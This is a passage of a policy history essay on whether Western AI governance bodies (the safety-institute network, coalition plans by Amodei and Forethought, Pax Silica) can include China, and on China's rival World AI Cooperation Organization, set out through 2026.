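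The United States had reasons unrelated to China for supporting the network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) presents it as a way to extend American leadership. It also points out that the European Union's AI Office was about to write codes of practice for advanced models, almost all of which came from American companies. Belonging to the same network as that office would help the United States influence the European rules. American officials had a similar reason to join GPAI in 2020.

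The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, sending mainly technical staff instead of diplomats. American, British and Singaporean testers had already run a pilot exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers about a text it had been given, and its performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results. If friendly institutes get different scores from the same model, rivals would have even more trouble deciding whether a disputed result came from a dangerous model, careless testing or a dishonest tester.

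### A new name and the work of 2026

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network also dropped "safety" from its name but kept the same members. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

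Two months later the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles such as deciding what a test is for before designing it, reporting methods so that others can repeat them, and stating how uncertain the results are. Another principle is to test in different languages, because a model's safeguards may work in one and fail in another. The members had not agreed on how much to publish about tests for dangerous abilities, since a detailed method might help someone reproduce the ability.

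The network's members completed their first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul later in 2026. The guidance covers how independent testers should choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure". Testers would explain their aims and methods openly but hold back details such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. The members plan to work next on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

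No Chinese participant appears in the network's public accounts of this work. The Chinese institutes can read the published guidance, so the members' main advantage is access to the discussions and to anything the testers don't publish.

American officials also became more open about their purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the standards agency that houses the American centre, lists the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". It names no country, but the phrase probably includes China. If so, the United States now treats the network at least partly as a bloc. The British announcements contain nothing similar, so not all ten members necessarily share this aim.

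### Why China was outside

The simplest explanation for China's absence in 2024 is that it had no official national institute to send. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by an American research group, found no such institute but identified five promising partners for different kinds of work. They included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a model-testing think tank inside the industry ministry; the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built a test covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons; and a committee that writes technical standards. A foreign institute could have worked with any of the five, but none represented China.

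China's lack of an institute does not fully explain its absence from the network, because some of the first members had no institute either. CSIS lists France, Kenya and Australia among the countries that apparently had not yet set up their institutes in November 2024. The founders could have offered China a place on the same terms.

They also had reasons to worry about what China would learn, since testers' techniques can help a competitor improve its own models. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) adds that testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack may involve information that governments keep secret even from some friendly countries. Companies might stop giving an institute early access to their models if they thought the results would spread beyond it. Several members, especially the United States, also worried about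 how China might misuse AI.

The risk of leaks is a stronger reason to withhold particular files than to exclude a country. The American and British institutes had much closer relations with AI companies than the others, and Adan and colleagues advised against giving even the existing members shared access to unreleased models. A network that withheld its most sensitive material from Kenya and Australia could have withheld it from China too. Members would still have had to worry about what people might reveal in meetings, and about an admitted rival complaining that it was denied information.

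Some Chinese scholars present China's absence as a choice. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, a China Daily article, Li and Li (2024) wrote that China wanted to distance itself from Western-centred efforts to set global norms and preferred the United Nations. They also insisted that China must not be excluded, which suggests that they were not satisfied with its staying away. Their explanation became less convincing three months later, when China presented its own counterpart institute.

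China also could not point to a published condition that it had met. Adan and colleagues note that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making any other decision. The founders could therefore admit Kenya without having to reject China.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China took more than a year to respond. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a national safety institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own bodies, and websites appeared in the Chinese institute's name. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a Chinese research network, but no official announcement followed for months.

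The China AI Safety and Development Association made its public debut in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its founders combined eight existing institutions rather than choosing one of them, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association's address is at Tsinghua, and several of its best-known people come from there, including the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity if people do nothing.

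The association mainly addressed a foreign audience. At launch, its website was only in English, and there, according to DigiChina, it described itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes elsewhere. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. The official list of Paris events called the association the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, made the same comparison in a Hong Kong newspaper and said the association had government support.

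In the document they presented in Paris, the organisers asked for the United Nations to be the main place for consultation and for the safety institutes to exchange advice on common risks. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" and on early warnings for systems that might cause a catastrophe. They were seeking a place among the institutes, though there is no public record that the association formally applied to join the network.

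The association gives foreign institutes a single point of contact, and it gives Chinese scientists who worry about extreme risks more standing at home. But Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found in mid-2025 that it seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. It did not test models, although some of its member institutions did, and it could not impose rules on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues were also unsure which part of the government backed it. A foreign institute that reached an understanding with the association therefore could not be certain that anyone in Beijing would feel bound by it.

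The loose structure of China's association should not in itself disqualify China from the network. Canada and France, both members, also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The association's lack of testers is a better objection, because the network exists to compare tests.

American law and politics create further obstacles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to American export restrictions, and members of Congress have proposed limits on AI research with China. Another of the association's institutions, a centre under the industry ministry, also does work for the military industry. Other countries have been freer to engage with Chinese organisations. Britain's institute approached some of them, and Singapore worked with the Beijing academy on *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.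 Both contacts took place outside the network, before or around the time the association appeared.

More than a year after the association's launch, the network still had only its original ten members. India, which announced a safety institute in January 2025, was not among them either. China may therefore be outside partly because the members have not admitted anyone new.

### Terms on which China could take part

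Adan and colleagues proposed *tiered membership*, in which participants would have different rights. Core members would have a national institute or its equivalent, good cybersecurity, and a vote. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the shared material but could not vote. Observers could be companies, universities or individual experts, and would take part only in particular projects.

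China could become an associate, with a regular place in the discussions but no power to block decisions. This would avoid the trouble that Russia's veto has caused in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The proposal compares this with Bletchley, where China attended some meetings and not others. But China did not endorse what the others decided without it, and it might not do so as an associate either. The associate tier was also intended mainly for countries whose safety work was just beginning. Beijing might find it humiliating to be an associate while Kenya voted, and permanent second-class status could push it towards organisations where it writes the rules. American officials might object to even this much access.

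The members could instead invite Chinese institutions or individual scientists as observers, without inviting the government. Raimondo hinted at this before the San Francisco meeting, and some Chinese experts attended sessions there. Inviting observers requires no decision about China's status and is easy to reverse. But observers cannot make commitments for their government, and they are not fully independent of it, because CAICT belongs to a ministry and the party oversees the universities. The Pugwash organisers faced the same problem with their Soviet guests and decided the conversations were still worth having.

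A third possibility is to restrict joint work to subjects on which a leak would do little harm. Adan and colleagues suggest four: how to set up an institute, which models to test and for what, software for running tests, and a common definition of an AI incident. They favour short projects for newcomers, so that a failed collaboration would end on a fixed date and teach the members something about the partner. Sceptics in Washington worry that even technical cooperation on safety could inadvertently improve Chinese systems with military uses. Another objection is that the safest subjects are often the least useful. For example, members could not use a shared definition of an incident to find out whether a new Chinese model can help design a pathogen.

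This last option still seems the most practical of the three. The members already publish much of their advice, so they would lose little by discussing it with Chinese testers first. In the Llama pilot, small differences in method mattered, and agreeing on methods before a crisis would make results exchanged later more believable. The option would not require the United States to accept China as a member, although a hostile American government could still block it.

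*Safer together*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, considers placing the network's secretariat inside the United Nations or the OECD. Hosting it at the United Nations would make it easier to work with countries outside the Western group, but might slow the institutes down and draw them away from the most advanced models. The same article suggests that the network build links with an AI centre that China runs with the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. That would connect two groups, one already controlled by each side, without addressing who can join the network.

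### A scientific report with Chinese advisers

The most inclusive joint project was the *International AI Safety Report*, a book-length review of the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. At Bletchley, all the countries present, including China, welcomed the British plan for the report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead the writers, and the participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. An interim edition appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

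According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the first full edition. Zeng sat on the advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, helped write it. Chinese experts thus had more influence on this report than they have had on the network's guidance.

The report avoided most of the difficulties that kept China out of the network. It summarises research and does not involve exchanging secret tests, so there is little to leak. It also makes no policy recommendations that a government would have to accept. But this means a government can support the report without changing anything.

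American support for the report proved less secure than Chinese support. China again backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States withheld its support, as Bengio confirmed at the time. The report still came out because his team writes it independently of the governments that back it.

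## 2024–2026: plans for a coalition of democracies that would open to others later

Neither GPAI nor the network of safety institutes published a plan for eventually including China. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed one in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Democracies would form a coalition, take the lead in AI, and use that lead to draw in other countries, in the end even their adversaries. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives a fuller version.

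Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because American chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and the coalition's governments and companies would be obvious customers. But Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, including any made by Anthropic. Researchers outside the company have made similar proposals, so the argument should be judged on its merits.

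### From "entente" to coalition

Amodei called the first version of his plan an "entente". *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), quotes his description of it. In this plan, the democracies secure their supply chain, expand AI development quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They use AI to gain military superiority, and they offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until it is in their interest to "give up competing with democracies" and take the same offer.

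Amodei likened the coalition's offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, but his plan would require rivals to stop competing, which Eisenhower did not ask of the Soviet Union. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is closer to the historical pattern. Western clubs admitted Russia after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his plan would also admit rivals after they had lost.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei assumes that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He suggests that a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He therefore wants coalition members to share chips and chip-making equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries.

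Members would also coordinate their safety rules. In Amodei's proposal for the United States, independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

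The coalition's members would also align their approval of new medicines, cooperate if AI destroyed jobs, and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it.

Amodei would begin with democracies and then admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet the standards. He would make membership as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out clear. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it does not, he thinks the coalition would put democracies in the best position to contain the regimes that remain repressive.

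It is easier to imagine an adversary accepting the terms in the 2026 essay than those in the 2024 essay, because it would have to meet standards rather than give up competing. The 2026 essay doesn't specify who would decide whether an applicant had met the standards, or by what vote.

### The case for starting with friends

A coalition of friendly states would be useful even if China never joined, because its members would have common tests and their police and intelligence agencies would share information about terrorists trying to build weapons with AI. Negotiators who insist on including every country from the start may end up with no agreement. A small group can also agree faster and start with stricter rules.

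The members would have something valuable to offer or withhold, which GPAI never had. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the most advanced AI depends on huge, visible infrastructure and on chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can focus on five to ten companies. Several countries essential to making those chips, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are American allies.

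The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could pool its members' land, electricity, capital and suppliers.

A lead could also give developers time to be careful. A company with a competitor close behind may be afraid to stop and investigate a worrying result. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly. If so, keeping the rival behind would improve safety as well as preserve the leader's power, provided the leader used the time to slow down.

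### Votes in proportion to shares

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that governments jointly build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, with votes based on shares in the project instead of use. Forethought calls the proposal unfinished and its details "almost certainly off-base", but it is the most concrete of the plans.

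The nine founders in Forethought's plan would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought leaves Taiwan out, despite its chip industry, to make Chinese participation more likely. It presumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, so it wants the founders to encourage China to join later.

| Who holds the shares | Portion |
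|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to later members, including companies | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

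If China bought the whole 23 per cent and every share carried a vote, it still could not block a major decision, because that takes more than a third of the votes. Even if every holder of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing voted with it, they would have only 33 per cent together, and the nine founders could narrowly pass the decision with their 67 per cent. China would be a large minority shareholder with a portion of the profits and some influence, but it would not have a veto, as Russia does in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

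The plan also lets companies buy shares, but without voting rights. If companies bought the 23 per cent instead and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It would then pass the two-thirds mark by itself and need only the agreement of six founders, a requirement that the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits.

A country could benefit without joining if it was in good standing, meaning that it had verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission and had not attacked members. It would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would also get votes and the right to buy the most advanced chips. A country not in good standing would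 lose all AI-related trade.

This would reward outsiders for adopting the rules without making them members. The admission rule is also generous, because rejecting an applicant willing to invest and obey the rules counts as a major decision. The founders would therefore need two-thirds of the votes to keep China out.

Forethought acknowledges that its project would be less legitimate than one led by the United Nations and less likely to include China, whose absence could lead to racing or conflict. It prefers the narrower project mainly because it thinks governments might actually agree to it.

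### The order of 12 June and the talks at Evian

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order made no distinction between allies such as Britain and rivals such as China. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), it came from the Commerce Department and cited national security. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

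The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days later. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that delegates discussed with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, an exemption that would have given a limited number of "trusted partners", countries or companies, access to the leading American models. The European Union wanted to study Mythos, which can find flaws in computer code and might help people attack banks. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* adds that wider access would help G7 countries build cyberdefences against rivals such as China. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron led talks on the idea with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies on the last day.

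The summit produced no published terms for becoming a trusted partner. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) records that the leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, and to have their cyber experts exchange more information. Macron expected progress on access within weeks, and reports of an American-led trusted-partner programme followed. The matter became less urgent on 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models were available again the next day.

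The other G7 governments had meanwhile seen how much they depended on the United States. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said at the summit that Europe needed to catch up (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). Bitter thinks these governments mean to cooperate with the United States while spending heavily to depend on it less.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their models before release. The administration has since dropped the request, but the episode gave Britain a further reason to worry. Amodei's plan depends on making membership attractive, and partners will value membership less if the leading member can suddenly withdraw the main benefit.

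### Pax Silica has no entrance exam

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is the closest governments have come to building Amodei's coalition. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at the group's launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the group had 25. A separate statement on spreading the use of AI had 35 signatories.

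The group's aims are industrial. Members cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres to depend less on vulnerable supply chains. When the group expanded in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave examples including $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum written with Stanford University. The group has adopted the part of Amodei's plan about sharing the supply chain, but not the one about testing dangerous models.

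In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Helberg said the United States would continue to expand the group "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", which gives applicants no specific criteria to meet. Members evidently don't have to be democracies, since Qatar, a monarchy, became the eighth member in January. MeriTalk describes the participants as "allied and trusted partners", which fairly summarizes how they got in. China's form of government would therefore not have to keep it out, but the group has no list of safety rules that China could adopt to earn admission.

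### Whether denial would bring China in

Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead and wants to tighten them. But the controls also push China to build its own chip industry, so they can slow it for several years and still leave it more self-sufficient. That industry would come too late to matter if the decisive AI systems arrive within those years, but otherwise the coalition would lose its best inducement for China to join, which is access to chips.

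The size of the lead also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That lead allows for a short pause, but it is much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen, and it would hardly force China to accept whatever terms the coalition offered.

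Other countries may not lose much by staying outside either. AInauten's *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, a summary of an Axios report, points out that Chinese models can become the default in many markets without being the best, because they are cheap and easy to adopt. Export controls that seem unpredictable push buyers towards them. The order of 12 June, which cut off paying customers in friendly countries without warning, must have strengthened this effect.

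Amodei's plan improves on existing export controls in one respect, because China would receive chips if it joined. But the plan would require convincing the existing members that China would not use the chips to overtake them, and convincing China that deliveries would continue, both of which would be difficult.

### A race that both sides could lose

Tegmark, whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works on AI safety, argues that a coalition racing ahead virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both will cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race". Nobody yet knows how to control AI that matches people at every mental task, so he thinks both sides would lose if either built it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

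The military side of the plan adds to the danger. A coalition that collects chips and drones while denying chips to China might call this defence, but Chinese leaders could see it as preparation to coerce or attack them, much as Russia distrusted NATO's enlargement. Current Affairs attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Even Forethought says that if the United States tried to build AGI alone, some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. China would have similar reasons to fear a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

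Forethought's answer is to give outsiders a financial stake in the project's success and promise to respect their sovereignty. The money might help, but the promise is weaker because the states making it would be too far ahead for anyone to hold them to it. Supporters of a coalition can also reply that the race has already begun, and that a leader is more likely to slow down if its rivals are not close behind.

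Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but could not build AGI until they had shown it to be safe. The two governments could later harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them. The plan requires neither a coalition nor a change of government in Beijing. But each government would have to decide that uncontrollable AI is a greater threat than the other's lead, and keep to that decision while unsure what the other was doing.

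A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI would be worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who mainly fears authoritarian rule will accept much more racing to prevent it.

### Rules written without the outsiders

A pathogen designed with AI would be just as dangerous to the coalition's members if the model came from a country outside it. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, therefore argues that a closed group would have two weaknesses: it could not see what was happening in the laboratories of countries it excluded, and those countries would have little reason to respect rules they had not helped write. He adds that Amodei's essay treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, though their weak health systems and cyberdefences leave them among the most exposed.

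Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification now, and wants the states most at risk to have a central part in setting testing standards. A body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

He raises the best counterexample himself. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. He concludes that governments should start developing verification methods early. One could as easily conclude that broad participation does not protect against a powerful state that dislikes the result.

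Ryan also cites the IAEA as an institution designed for rivals as well as friends. That is true of the final statute, but eight friendly governments wrote the first draft. A coalition might draft AI rules the same way, as long as it let China join the drafting before the text was final. Monitoring foreign laboratories would be harder. The members could test their own models for years without learning anything about a model a Chinese company was training, unless they relied on spies or made a separate agreement with China.

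### Beginning with Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, have drafted an agreement that would instead begin with the United States and China and bring in everyone else later. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

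The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement, and could add others with significant power over AI. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is a thousand times lower than Forethought's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would have exceeded it. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners used them. They would also ban some research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

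Because the United States and China would not trust each other, the draft gives special support to each country's efforts to verify compliance independently. It does not mention democracy as a condition of taking part, and neither country would be joining the other's bloc.

Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction those that refuse to join. Members would also restrict chip exports and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere. India or France might see this as a bloc of two that had written the rules without them. Excluding either country at first would do less damage than excluding China, since neither is close to the frontier of AI, but it would raise Ryan's objection about legitimacy again.

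The draft agreement explicitly requires the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues also accept that inspections might expose secrets and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Amodei's coalition would require much less of the United States at first and would leave the hardest negotiation for later.

### Conditions China could accept

Much of what Amodei would require has little to do with how a country is governed. A one-party state can test whether models can help make biological weapons, protect the models from theft, report accidents and stop a dangerous release. China and the United States would probably disagree over who does the testing. China would prefer a Chinese agency, and the United States would not believe its results without some way to check them. But the Soviet Union eventually let American scientists measure explosions at its nuclear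 test site while still a communist state.

The condition on repression is different. Amodei wants a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, which the Chinese leadership could adopt without sharing power. He also wants oversight of such weapons by courts and legislatures, limits on mass analysis of personal data, and a right for people in disputes with the government to use AI as capable as the government's own. In a country where the party controls the courts, these measures would either mean little or take away some of the means by which it rules. Chinese leaders would probably regard them as a demand for a different political system. The United States does not yet meet all of them either, since Amodei's list includes closing a gap in American law that allows bulk surveillance with purchased data.

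The coalition's members would promise to defend each other against adversaries' AI, so China could hardly join until they stopped regarding it as an adversary.

Forethought sets no political test, but China would have trouble with its terms. Members need permission for their largest training runs, and because such permission is not among the major decisions, the United States could presumably refuse a Chinese request with its own 52 per cent. Beijing would have much the same reason to reject these terms as Moscow had to reject the Baruch Plan.

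A rival could more easily accept limits that applied equally to the founders, and a judge that no single country controlled. Belfield suggests doing this by combining an American-led partnership of allies with two separate institutions, one modelled on the IAEA and the other on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The allies could keep defence and the supply chain to themselves while China took part in the safety rules. But chips are the allies' best inducement, and the partnership would exist partly to withhold them from China. The allies would have to sell China some chips under supervision, giving up part of their lead, or hope that China wanted the safety rules for their own sake.

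## 2025–2026: China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations forums

In July 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the United States could join. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. The question of whether Western blocs can later include their rivals therefore also applies to WAICO, with the United States and its allies as the rivals. Over the same period the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for all its member states, where neither China nor the United States needs the other's approval to take part.

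### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* noted that China had not yet released details of the charter.

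President Xi Jinping promoted the plan that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea. Tanner and colleagues write that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. In June 2026 Beijing was speeding up its preparations and still welcoming everyone, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

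Twenty-nine countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and no country had formally announced before then that it would join, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). There is no sign that the United States or its allies helped draft the agreement. Eight more governments signed it on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

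On 6 November, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organization had 38 founding members and invited more countries to join. He also said China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia published a decision to accept the agreement on 18 November. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

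### What the agreement provides

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system.

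The fullest description of how WAICO will work is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, an office in Beijing that follows Chinese standards for European standards organisations. It describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may become a member. The Council can also set up working groups and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

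SESEC gives no voting rule, funding formula or number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect, and describes WAICO as still settling its leadership and governance. The voting rule would determine how much influence the United States would have as a member. Under a consensus rule, it would have a veto from the day it joined. Under majority voting, China and the developing countries could outvote it on everything. If votes were proportional to financial contributions, the largest contributor would have the most votes, and at the start that would probably be China.

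Only a small part of the agreement seems to concern safety. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three objectives: promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, widening cooperation, and improving access to the technology. The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make countries' systems work together and support open-source software. A common standard could include safety tests, but none of these accounts mentions testing before release, accident reporting or inspection.

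Almost all the work China has promised so far is about access. In Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. On safety, he said China would improve its own laws and standards. WAICO therefore starts about where GPAI is on the scale from principles to inspected limits, though it has more benefits to offer.

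This balance goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi's government launched in 2023. Its text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, gives equal weight to development and security. The two can merge in practice, since WAICO treats safety largely as spreading AI capabilities to states that lack them, says Veronika Blablová, one of three experts interviewed for CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

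"Safety" also means something different in Beijing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese regulators as concerned mainly with keeping AI output within state content rules. Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, expects proposals about losing control of AI to get little support there, and thinks proposals about criminals using it for cyber, biological or chemical attacks would do better. But Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Chinese leaders may have a broader view of safety than their regulators do, or may simply find the language useful with foreign visitors.

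### Who signed and who stayed away

SESEC names 37 of the members.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
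| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

By a Chinese estimate, the 37 signatory countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population. None belongs to the OECD or NATO. Thirteen of them are African, as were ten of the first 29, so participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were wrong to say that WAICO had few African participants. They had better grounds for calling it more an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments.

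Most of the members that gave reasons for joining wanted technology and partners. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's government presented its signature as part of its growing commitment to AI and a way to strengthen its digital partnerships. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. Seven members are in Southeast Asia, where China had been "making inroads" by helping countries build their AI skills, according to an Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web.

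Far more governments attended the Shanghai conference than signed. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke there and welcomed Chinese help against online fraud, but Thailand is not among the 37 signatories. India and Saudi Arabia, which belong to GPAI, are not among them either.

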